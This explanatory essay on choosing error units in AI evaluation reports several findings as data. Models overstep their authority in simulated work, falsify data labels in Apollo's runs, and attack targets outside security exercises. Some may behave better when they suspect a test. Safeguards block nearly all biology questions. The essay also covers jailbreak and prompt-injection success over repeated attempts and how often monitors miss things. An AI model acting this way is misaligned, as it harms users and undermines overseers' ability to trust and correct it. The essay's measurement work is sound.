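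The share of users is higher than the share of messages because most people send many messages a week and only some of an affected person's messages show the signs. If the average user sent 70 messages a week, the figures for psychosis and mania would mean that each affected user sent about ten messages with such signs. Each affected user sends at least one such message, so the two figures are compatible only if the average user sends at least seven messages a week.

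The Decoder calculates that, with about 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. The week is also part of the unit. The yearly share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania would still be 0.07% if the same people showed them every week, but about 3.6% if different people did each week and the user base stayed the same.

All of these figures measure how often ChatGPT faces a sensitive situation, so finding the number of people who receive an unsafe reply also requires a failure rate. Suppose 1.2 million people each send ten relevant messages in a week and 1% of the replies are unsafe. That makes 120,000 unsafe replies, which could go to as many as 120,000 people if each got one, or as few as 12,000 if each got ten. If failures were independent, about 115,000 people would receive at least one.

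The estimates are uncertain because the signs are rare. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. If its detection system wrongly flagged one ordinary message in 10,000, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.01%.

### Serious flags in simulated work

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI estimated how often the model would overstep its authority in ordinary work. It had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the end of each of 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

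1. OpenAI kept the conversation up to the last turn exactly as it was.
2. Each model wrote a new final turn, which could include running code and using tools. Another language model simulated the tools' replies.
3. A monitoring model read the turn, including the agent's reasoning, and graded any misconduct from 0 to 4.

A grade of 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. A grade of 4 means the behaviour is part of a broader plan, and neither model received a 4.

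| Flags | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious (3 or higher) | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) | 53% |
| Minor (1 or 2) | 19.5% | 13.6% | 30% |

These figures are shares of final turns, although OpenAI gives them as shares of tasks. A whole task may have many turns, and each gives the agent another chance to go wrong. If a task had 20 turns, each with the same independent risk as the final turn, Astra would receive a serious flag on about 1.2% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on about 2.7%. Astra's rate would still be roughly half of Sol's. For minor flags, the shares would be 95% and 99%, and the improvement would be hard to see.

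Real tasks may differ from this calculation in either direction. The last turn may be riskier than the others, because the agent publishes its work and reports on it then, or it may be safer because the difficult steps are over. Keeping the earlier turns fixed also means that the new model never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. But both models face the same situations, which makes the comparison much fairer than one based on the tasks that people happened to give each model.

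There are few serious flags, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. If the flags are independent, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%. OpenAI ran a similar comparison for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, and found 42 serious flags in 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a 36% reduction, with a plausible range of about 6% to 57%.

Some of Astra's apparent improvement could also come from recognising that the tasks were simulated. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This doesn't rule out awareness that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

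Even at these low rates, a company whose agents took a million such turns a day would get about 630 serious flags a day with Astra and 1,350 with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that the results describe its own internal work better than its customers' use.

### Runs, samples and transcripts

Other safety tests count whole runs. Apollo Research, a lab that studies deception by AI models, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When told in its instructions that inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs.

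If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, as it did GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of finding no false labels. The count measures how often Astra cheated, not how much bad data it produced.

Apollo doesn't consider the low rate strong evidence that Astra is well aligned, because Astra often showed that it suspected a test. It did so in 41.1% of samples across Apollo's tests at one level of reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the highest.

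Small changes to a task can affect a failure rate far more than whether failures are counted per run or per step. The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated security exercises that it could not easily solve. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples (12%). When they more clearly ruled it out, Astra did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Either rate is incomplete without the instructions that produced it.

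Anthropic reports awareness of testing per transcript for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the figure as 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A transcript counts if the model's internal activity shows that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. One such choice is enough, so longer transcripts have more chances to count. The 43% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 9.6% for Astra, which covers only awareness that the model expressed in its reasoning during simulated office work.

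A summary of a model's jailbreak resistance needs to state the unit of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted when its newest models refuse high-risk requests after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". If a jailbreak's success rate rose from 0.2% to 0.4% per attempt, a user who tried once would hardly notice. But for someone who made 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise from 33% to 55%.

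### Do per-attempt rates understate the risk?

Security researchers have good reason to distrust low per-attempt failure rates. At a failure rate of 0.21%, an attacker with 500 independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. One success may also enable many more attacks, since a method that works on one copy of a model will often work on the others. For this reason, OpenAI treats jailbreaks that work across many different requests as a particularly important threat.

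The number of attempts in a test can also be unrealistic. OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help, so an attacker who loses access after five attempts would never reach 200. Other attackers don't need to retry. At a single-attempt success rate of 0.21%, someone who sends one hostile email to each of 100,000 agents would breach about 210 of them, whatever the success rate within 15 attempts.

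A common reply is that worst-case tests greatly exaggerate the danger of ordinary use, and OpenAI's results support this. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the prompts in one set of biological jailbreaks, because automated attackers had written them specifically to defeat earlier models. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak, in 3.0% of cases in simulated workplaces full of deliberate traps, but it received serious flags on only 0.063% of the final turns in OpenAI employees' tasks. The two measures define failure differently, but the traps probably account for most of the nearly 50-fold gap.

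Hard tests can also exaggerate improvements. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares two versions of GPT-5 on difficult mental health cases. The rate of unsafe responses fell by 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%. OpenAI estimated that in real ChatGPT traffic, the rate of responses falling short of its standards for such conversations fell by only 65%. For emotional reliance, the reduction was 95% on the test and about 80% in real traffic.

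The reply is convincing for accidents but not for attackers, who are not a random sample of users and look for the cases where a model is weakest. A company that lets an agent read email from strangers should use the success rate within as many attempts as an attacker could realistically make. If 1,000 attackers a year each made 15 attempts, and Gray Swan's results applied, about 85 would succeed against Astra and 270 against GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that wants to know how many customers will receive an unsafe reply by accident should instead count the customers affected by failures in representative conversations.

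## Errors per decision

A model makes some decisions itself, such as blocking an email, passing an exam answer or approving a refund. In other cases a person decides after reading the model's answer, as when a doctor picks a treatment. Tests of these decisions need people as well as a model, because people may overlook, misread or correct what the model wrote.

An error in a response doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. If a model's report puts one supplier's price 6% below another's when the real gap is 4%, the buyer still chooses the cheaper supplier. But if a clinic copies a model's dosage table into its handbook and one row is wrong, that single error can affect every patient who gets the drug.

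### Pass marks that absorb errors

In Zhu's study of automated grading, Claude Haiku 4.5 misjudged 4.72% of checklist items. If errors were independent, about 38% of the ten-item checklists would contain at least one mistake. Zhu also measured errors per decision, where an answer passed if it contained enough of the ten items. Far fewer of these pass-or-fail decisions were wrong.

| Items needed to pass | Wrong decisions out of 180 | Error rate per decision |
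|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 13 | 7.2% |
| 6 | 18 | 10.0% |
| 7 | 15 | 8.3% |

The main reason is that a grading mistake changes the decision only if it moves the score across the pass mark. Nearly all of Haiku's mistakes raised the score. It gave credit for 10.4% of the items an answer lacked and rejected only 0.1% of the items an answer contained. If the pass mark is five, an answer with eight items passes whether or not Haiku credits it with a ninth. An answer with four items should fail, but it passes if Haiku wrongly credits any of the six missing items. If those mistakes are independent, this happens 48% of the time. For an answer with three items, which needs two mistakes to pass, the chance is 16%.

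Mistakes also cluster, with three of the 13 questions accounting for 46 of the 85. Several mistakes on one checklist can make only one decision wrong, but clustering explains much less of the gap than the pass mark does. If the true scores follow a beta-binomial distribution with the mean and spread that Zhu reports, independent mistakes would make roughly 6% to 9% of decisions wrong, close to the measured 4% to 10%. Clustering can also increase the number of wrong decisions, because an answer that is two items short passes only if Haiku makes two mistakes on it.

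The error rate is higher when counted only over answers that should have failed. At a pass mark of five, in nearly all 13 wrong decisions Haiku passed an answer that should have failed. Under the same assumption about scores, about 57 of the 180 answers should have failed, so Haiku wrongly passed more than one in five of those.

Haiku's output was unusable for another 30 answers, and a real exam would need a decision on those too. At a pass mark of five, failing all 30 would raise the error rate over all 210 answers to 14.8%, and counting each as a wrong decision would raise it to 20.5%.

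### Decisions that one error can spoil

Some decisions require every condition to hold, so a mistake on one condition can make the whole decision wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied court rulings against people who never responded to a debt collector's lawsuit. Law students checked each case against seven legal requirements, either unaided or with recommendations from an AI assistant.

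Depending on the requirement, the unaided students misjudged 3% to 22% of cases. They were wrong 27% of the time about whether a case had any defect that the collector should fix by amending the complaint. That decision depends on several requirements, so one mistaken "not satisfied" is enough to send back a valid case. With the assistant, the error rates were 1% to 12% per requirement and 17% for the combined decision.

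A standing rule can spoil even more decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users to approve each command, but they can also approve a whole class of commands in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of the active users of the command-line version had created such a rule by June 2026. If a rule is too broad, the single decision to create it approves every dangerous command it covers.

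Fixing a shared cause can prevent many errors. In Zhu's study, five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 grading mistakes, so rewriting those five items could prevent up to 29% of the mistakes.

### False alarms per case and per alarm

For each action an agent takes, a monitor decides whether to raise an alarm. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 0.1% are harmful. The monitor detects 90% of the harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the harmless ones. That makes 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones.

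The monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions, but 92% of its alarms are false. A developer needs the first figure to know how often the monitor will interrupt legitimate work, while an analyst who has to investigate every alarm needs the second.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how common harm is. If 10% of actions were harmful, the same monitor would raise 90,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms would be false. In general, if a share h of actions is harmful and the monitor flags a share d of harmful actions and a share f of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are false is f(1 − h)/(f(1 − h) + dh). With 0.1% of actions harmful, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be true. A test set that is half attacks therefore makes a monitor's alarms look much more trustworthy than they will be in normal use.

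For content filters, a third possible denominator is everything users post. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* covers hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta removed less than 1% of this content and estimates that it removed less than 0.1% by mistake. If the shares were exactly 1% and 0.1%, one removal in ten would be wrong, and there would be 100 million mistaken removals for every 100 billion posts.

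Reporting only an upper limit on an error rate can also hide a large change. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the share of content wrongly removed stayed below 0.1%, although the number of false positives more than doubled. A rise from 0.03% to 0.07%, for example, would fit both statements.

### From actions to sessions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model decides whether to block each risky command, so the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false alarm rate per action of 0.4%, the share of harmless calls the system blocked in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. The system also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 30%.

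A user may care more about how often a session contains at least one false alarm. If false alarms are independent, the per-session rates are as follows.

| Harmless actions in a session | Sessions with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 200 | 55% |

A large share of the same system's alarms can also be false. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the system catches 83% of the dangerous actions, about 83% of its alarms are false.

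Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, contain at least one blocked action. Some of those blocks are correct. If false alarms were independent and occurred on 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions would contain at least one. If Gusto's sessions are typically longer than that, either its false alarms cluster in a few sessions or its rate per action is below 0.4%.

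Rates for other safeguards have been published per session. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, safeguards passed some requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model in less than 5% of sessions. Some of those requests were harmless. If every session had 20 requests, a rate of 5% per session would mean 0.25% of requests if one request was passed on in each affected session, and 5% if all 20 were.

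The average also hides differences between users. A biologist could have run into the safeguards every day while most users never saw them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.2% to 55.6% when independent testers counted the safeguards' refusals as failures.

#### People and a model judging the same commands

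Anthropic also compared auto mode with human approval. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, each coding session included one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode alone stopped 800 commands, and the tester alone stopped six.

The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A per-decision error rate measured on someone's first few requests would therefore underestimate the rate over a long day's work.

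The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The experiment also measured only missed dangers, so a system that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The 89% is meaningful only together with a low false alarm rate.

### When the model with more errors causes less loss

Counting errors per decision treats a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad. Expected loss gives each its own cost, much as the penalties for wrong answers did for factual questions. If a share h of actions is harmful, and the monitor misses a share m of those and wrongly blocks a share f of the rest, then the expected loss per decision is:

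h × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − h) × f × (cost of a false alarm).

Auto mode provides real values for m and f. It has two stages, a quick filter and a slower check of whatever the filter blocks. The filter alone misses 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. With both stages, auto mode misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. The table applies these rates to 100,000 actions, assuming 100 are dangerous and each miss costs $500.

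| | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 8,492 | 400 |
| Missed dangerous actions | 6.6 | 17 |
| Loss if a false alarm costs $0.10 | $4,149 | $8,540 |
| Loss if a false alarm costs $1 | $11,792 | $8,900 |

The filter alone makes about 20 times as many errors as the two stages together, but it causes half the loss if a false alarm costs ten cents. If a false alarm costs a dollar, using both stages is cheaper. When one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the filter alone is cheaper only if a miss costs more than about 780 times as much as a false alarm.

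Anthropic uses both stages. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent looks for a safer way to do the same thing. However, Claude Code stops the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. With the filter alone, an average session would reach 20 false alarms after about 235 harmless actions. Each false alarm would then be more disruptive than a retry, and a formula that gives each type of error a fixed weight doesn't capture this.

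Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. Two months later, it rewrote the rules that define harmful content and retrained the safeguard on them, which cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests but gives no miss rate, so the effect on expected loss is unclear.

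In the court study, students with the AI assistant made almost as many errors as unaided students, but the mix of errors was different. One requirement was that the debt collector must not request more than the amount in the original complaint. In 204 reviews, 18 of which involved a request that broke this rule, unaided students missed seven defects and wrongly objected to about 13 valid requests. Students with the AI assistant missed one defect and wrongly objected to about 17 valid requests. The error rate fell only from 10% to 9%, but the expected loss fell much further if an inflated judgment against a debtor does more harm than a delay for the collector.

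The main weakness of expected loss is that someone has to set the costs. A debt collector, a debtor and a court would probably choose different ones, and each could prefer a different reviewer based on the same data.

### Decisions people make with AI answers

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in an AI system's answers and in the decisions physicians made after seeing them. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, saw the AI's answer with quotations from its sources, and could then change their own answer, giving 736 decisions in total. The physicians were wrong 29.2% of the time before seeing the AI's answer and 17.4% after. The AI was wrong in 12.5% of cases.

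The physicians' final decisions were better than their first answers but worse than the AI's. The published counts also show where the final errors came from.

| AI's answer | Cases | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 92 | 61 |
| Right | 644 | 67 |

A third of the AI's errors did not lead to a wrong final decision, because the physician kept a correct answer. More than half of the wrong final decisions, 67 in all, came after the AI had given the right answer. In 61 of these, the physician had started with a wrong answer and never reached the right one. In the other six, the physician abandoned a correct answer.

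The quoted sources helped when the AI was right but could mislead when it was wrong. Among physicians who started with the right answer and saw a wrong one from the AI, those who thought a source supported the AI gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for the others. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't vary the sources experimentally. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the overall improvement may have come from reconsidering.

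*Beyond AI advice* (2026) offers a formula for such cases. Let H be the person's accuracy and A the AI's. Let r be the share of right advice that people follow when they start out wrong, and w the share of wrong advice they follow when they start out right. The share of correct final decisions is then:

HA + H(1 − A)(1 − w) + (1 − H)Ar.

The three terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person resists wrong advice, and where the person accepts correct advice. In the physicians' study, r was 64% and w was 35%, so the formula predicts that 15.9% of final decisions would be wrong. The actual share was slightly higher, partly because the formula assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are independent. The physicians and the AI were both wrong in 44 cases, compared with about 27 expected if their errors were independent.

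According to the formula, halving the AI's error rate would reduce wrong final decisions only from 15.9% to 13.2%. Raising r to 90% would reduce them to 9.3% if the physicians didn't also accept more wrong advice. That condition is hard to meet, since anything that makes right answers more convincing may do the same for wrong ones. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), analyses by GPT-5.1 had a helpful rate of 25.6% but also a harmful rate of 2.4%.

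Final decisions can also be better than the AI's answers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people teamed up with AI models on quiz-style questions and could adopt a model's answer or keep their own. The teams did better than the best AI on each team, even when the researchers picked that AI separately for every question. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the US law school admission test and an AI that got 40% of them wrong. Participants who saw its explanations accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, which implies a final error rate of about 27%.

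Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging result, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked which conditions might be responsible and what to do. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The table compares the share of wrong answers or decisions in four of these studies. The figures for Worledge and colleagues are averages over the seven legal requirements.

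| Study | AI alone | People without the AI | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 29.2% | 17.4% |
| Worledge and colleagues | 7% | 12% | 6% |
| *AI, Take the Wheel* | about 25% | almost two thirds | 18.3% |
| Bean and colleagues, naming a relevant condition | 5.1% | over 50% | over 65% |

Bean and colleagues found that the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full description, but only 66% to 73% of the time in conversations with participants. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. Even when a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, many participants didn't include it in their final answer, perhaps because only about a third of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct.

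The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a more accurate model might not have fixed the problem, since these models already got 95% right when they had all the facts. The physicians and law students did better partly because their AI systems worked from the complete question or case file. An error rate measured on complete descriptions is weak evidence of how often people will decide wrongly when they have to describe the problem themselves.

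## From a measured rate to a deployment decision

A company that wants to use a model to write to its customers usually starts with an error rate that someone else measured on different prompts, often in a different unit. The argument for choosing an error unit that fits the intended use has three premises.

1. An error rate helps someone decide whether to deploy a model only if its unit is the one on which the cost or harm falls.
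2. Published error rates often use a different unit.
3. Converting a rate requires knowing how many small units each large one contains and how strongly errors cluster, and developers seldom publish both.

If all three are true, a published rate alone will rarely settle whether to deploy a model.

The first premise is slightly too strong. If 0.001% of a model's claims are wrong and its letters contain ten claims each, at most 0.01% of the letters contain an error, however the errors cluster. A company that can tolerate errors in 0.1% of its letters doesn't need a more exact figure. The premise holds if it also allows rates that can be converted to the right unit closely enough for the decision.

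Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example of a published rate per prompt that can't be converted exactly into a rate per response. Anthropic tested Claude 2, a model from 2023, on 328 prompts and found a response more harmful than a standard refusal for four of them, or 1.2%. But it sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and didn't publish how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between four and 20 harmful responses, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

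In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents described how far the outcomes depended on one another.

### Reliability for a particular user and use

Zhao argues that a model has no single reliability. Two people can run the same program and experience different failure rates because one enters the inputs that trigger a fault much more often. They may also disagree about what counts as a failure. Reliability is therefore the probability that a service does what specified users require, under specified conditions, for a specified amount of future use.

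Zhao lists ten things an assessor has to settle before estimating this probability:

- the claim to be tested;
- the statistical unit;
- what counts as a failure, and how severe it is;
- who or what judges the outcome;
- how failures arise over time;
- how far outcomes depend on one another;
- the operational profile;
- how much the result changes when users word the same request differently;
- the statistical uncertainty;
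- how long the result stays valid as the model and its users change.

The statistical unit affects most of the later items. For example, two responses in one conversation depend on each other much more than two conversations with different customers do. For a simple sorting job, one prompt and its response may be a suitable unit. A billing dispute may take several exchanges to resolve, so Zhao treats the whole conversation as the unit.

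In Zhao's invented example, a company will accept a billing assistant only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations contain a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the 95% upper bound is 2.9%, so the company doesn't accept it. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give these figures. If the failure rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need more than twice as many conversations to bring the upper bound below 2.5%.

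Zhao proposes a research programme and hasn't tested the whole method. The operational profile is likely to be the hardest part for a new service, because nobody yet knows what its users will ask.

### One standard unit or many

If every buyer measured errors in its own unit, nobody could compare two models without testing both. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists comparability, external validity (how well a test reflects actual use) and cost control as aims of test design. These aims often conflict. For example, a test built from one company's letters is expensive and of little use to anyone else, but a test that every developer can run is unlikely to resemble those letters.

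A sensible compromise is to use shared tests to pick a few candidates, then test those in the error unit that matters for the deployment. The shortlist shouldn't be too short, because the models' ranking can change when the unit changes.

Small units are also quicker to grade. Checking a date takes seconds, while checking whether an agent closed an account correctly may mean reading dozens of steps. But the Network warns that automating grading favours whatever a machine can score easily over what the evaluator wanted to know.

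Small units are often better for finding and fixing faults, which Zhao distinguishes from deciding whether to accept a system. Someone looking for faults deliberately picks hard and suspicious cases, whereas an acceptance decision requires cases in the proportions that users will produce, even if that turns up fewer new faults.

Zhao illustrates the difference with Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of them would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

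Another objection is that large units have arbitrary boundaries. A claim is fairly easy to recognise, even though graders split text differently, while the end of a billing dispute is much less clear. Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 conversations. It resolves 850 correctly, gives wrong advice in 30 and passes 80 to an employee, and the customer gives up in the other 40. The failure rate is 3% if only wrong advice counts, 7% if abandoned conversations count too, and 15% if the company also counts conversations passed to an employee because it wanted the assistant to manage without one.

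These boundaries are a choice, and the company can't avoid making it by measuring claims instead. It still has to decide whether an abandoned conversation is a failure, because it will have to deal with the customer. Zhao recommends defining the start, the end and each possible outcome precisely enough that independent assessors would count the same way.

The most serious objection to letting developers choose the error unit is that they can choose a flattering one. A developer could report errors per claim for a model that writes long answers and errors per response for one that writes short answers, and say that each unit suits the model's use. A compulsory standard unit would prevent this, though it could still favour some models. If the standard were errors per claim, every developer could lower its model's error rate by adding easy claims to the answers.

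The person deciding on deployment, rather than the developer, should choose the error unit before seeing the results. Developers should also publish enough detail for others to calculate the rate in other units.

### Harms with no known exposure

Even with a well-chosen unit, nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many of those units occur. Santoro argues that this number is unknown for most harms from AI. Self-driving cars are the exception, because companies in the United States have to report crashes and the vehicles record how far they drive, so regulators can calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies.

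Nobody knows how many deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) exist or how many people have seen them. An estimated 99% of the Fortune 500 use software to track job applicants, but employers don't have to disclose when AI helped to screen someone. If 200 rejected applicants proved that such software had discriminated against them, the rate of proven cases would be one in 5,000 for a million AI-influenced decisions and one in 500,000 for 100 million.

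Better records could close some of these gaps. Hospitals could count AI-assisted decisions if their electronic records marked them, but most records don't. Santoro also wants hospitals to break down the rates by race, gender and insurance status. An overall harm rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for nine in ten patients and 5.5% for the rest.

A rate can be unfair even when the exposure is known. Motorway miles are usually easier than city miles, so a company could lower its crash rate by driving more on motorways without improving its cars. Regulators need to know what kind of miles the cars drove as well as how many.

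A company deploying a model is better placed than a regulator to estimate how many failures to expect, because it can count its own letters or calls. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) suggests multiplying that count by the failure rate. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it does change how many happen on the worst day. A service that averages ten failures a day may have about ten every day or 300 on one day each month, which affects how many people should be ready to deal with them.

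### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a model completes n independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

After 500 clean runs, the upper bound is therefore 0.6%. The model may never fail, but the evidence is compatible with 6,000 failures in a million runs. The bound rises to about 4.7/n if the test produces one failure and about 6.3/n if it produces two.

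Kaur calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass a test with no failures. The two middle columns match the sizes of existing public tests.

| True failure rate | 250 runs | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

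Zero failures in 520 runs is strong evidence that a model fails less than once in 100 runs. It is almost no evidence about whether the model fails once in 10,000 runs, because a model with that failure rate would also nearly always complete 520 runs without failing.

A small test that allows no failures also rejects many good models. If a company needs a failure rate below 0.6% and requires 500 runs without a failure, a model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 39% chance of being rejected. A larger test that allows a few failures rejects good models less often.

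Comparing two models takes more evidence than putting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Kaur finds that 299 runs without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 runs of each model.

Testing alone can't provide enough evidence about very rare failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by observation would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock. A deployment decision therefore has to rely heavily on evidence about the system's design, limits on what it can do, and monitoring in use.

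These bounds apply only to runs like those in the test. If the test prompts don't resemble what users will send, even a million runs without a failure don't bound the failure rate in actual use.

### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

Evaluators often run an agent several times on each task, which makes the sample look larger than it is. Suppose an agent attempts 15 tasks five times each, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5. The design effect, the correction used earlier for claims within a response, is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5, or 3. The 75 attempts therefore provide as much information about the agent's average success rate as one attempt at each of 25 different tasks.

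Further repeats add little. If attempts at the same task have a correlation of ρ, even unlimited attempts at it are worth only 1/ρ independent attempts, so these 15 tasks can never be worth more than 30 independent attempts. Repeated grading has the same limit. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times, and on one test the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

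García-Carrasco and colleagues allowed for this by using the cluster bootstrap in their study of 15 data-engineering tasks, in which each model attempted every task five times.

1. Draw 15 tasks at random from the original 15, allowing the same task to appear more than once.
2. Keep all five attempts at each task drawn, and calculate the pass rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

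A Qwen model with nine billion parameters passed 80.0% of its attempts, and its interval runs from 62.7% to 93.3%. Treating the 75 attempts as independent would give about 70% to 87%. Across the study, intervals based on tasks were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those based on attempts.

#### These tasks or tasks like them

The right interval depends on whether the evaluator cares about these particular tasks or about similar ones. Let b be the variance in success rates between tasks, and w the average variance between attempts at the same task. With N tasks and R attempts at each, the variance of the overall pass rate is:

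- (b + w/R)/N, if the tasks are a sample from a larger population;
- w/(NR), if the evaluator cares only about these tasks.

The correlation ρ between attempts at the same task is b/(b + w), where b is the variance between tasks and w is the variance within them. If an agent passes 80% of attempts and ρ is 0.5, then b and w are both 0.08. With 15 tasks and five attempts at each, the 95% margin on the pass rate is about 16 percentage points either way when estimating performance on similar tasks, and about six points when estimating performance on these 15 tasks alone. Pooling all 75 attempts as if they were independent gives a margin of about nine points, which is too narrow for similar tasks and too wide for these 15.

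*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when 16 models attempted 99 programming problems five times each. Pooled intervals were about half the right width for new problems and about twice the right width for those 99. The median correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.74, because models usually either solved a problem on all five attempts or failed all five. With suitable intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate.

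NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* likewise shows that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the larger population of similar questions. A company choosing a model for future work needs the confidence interval for that population, which is wider.

An evaluator can't simply reuse a correlation from another study, because it depends on both the tasks and the agent (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, 2025). A test that mixes very easy and very hard tasks will produce a high correlation even for an agent that behaves erratically on the tasks in between. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per problem were enough for a useful estimate.

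Repeated runs are still worthwhile when new tasks are expensive, which for the programming problems meant that writing and checking a new problem cost more than about 3.5 runs. They are also necessary for measuring pass^k.

#### Too few tasks

Intervals based on tasks can be unreliable when there are few tasks. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 groups for this kind of analysis. With 11 to 20 groups, tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. García-Carrasco and colleagues have 15 tasks, so they call their intervals approximate and treat them as descriptions of those tasks.

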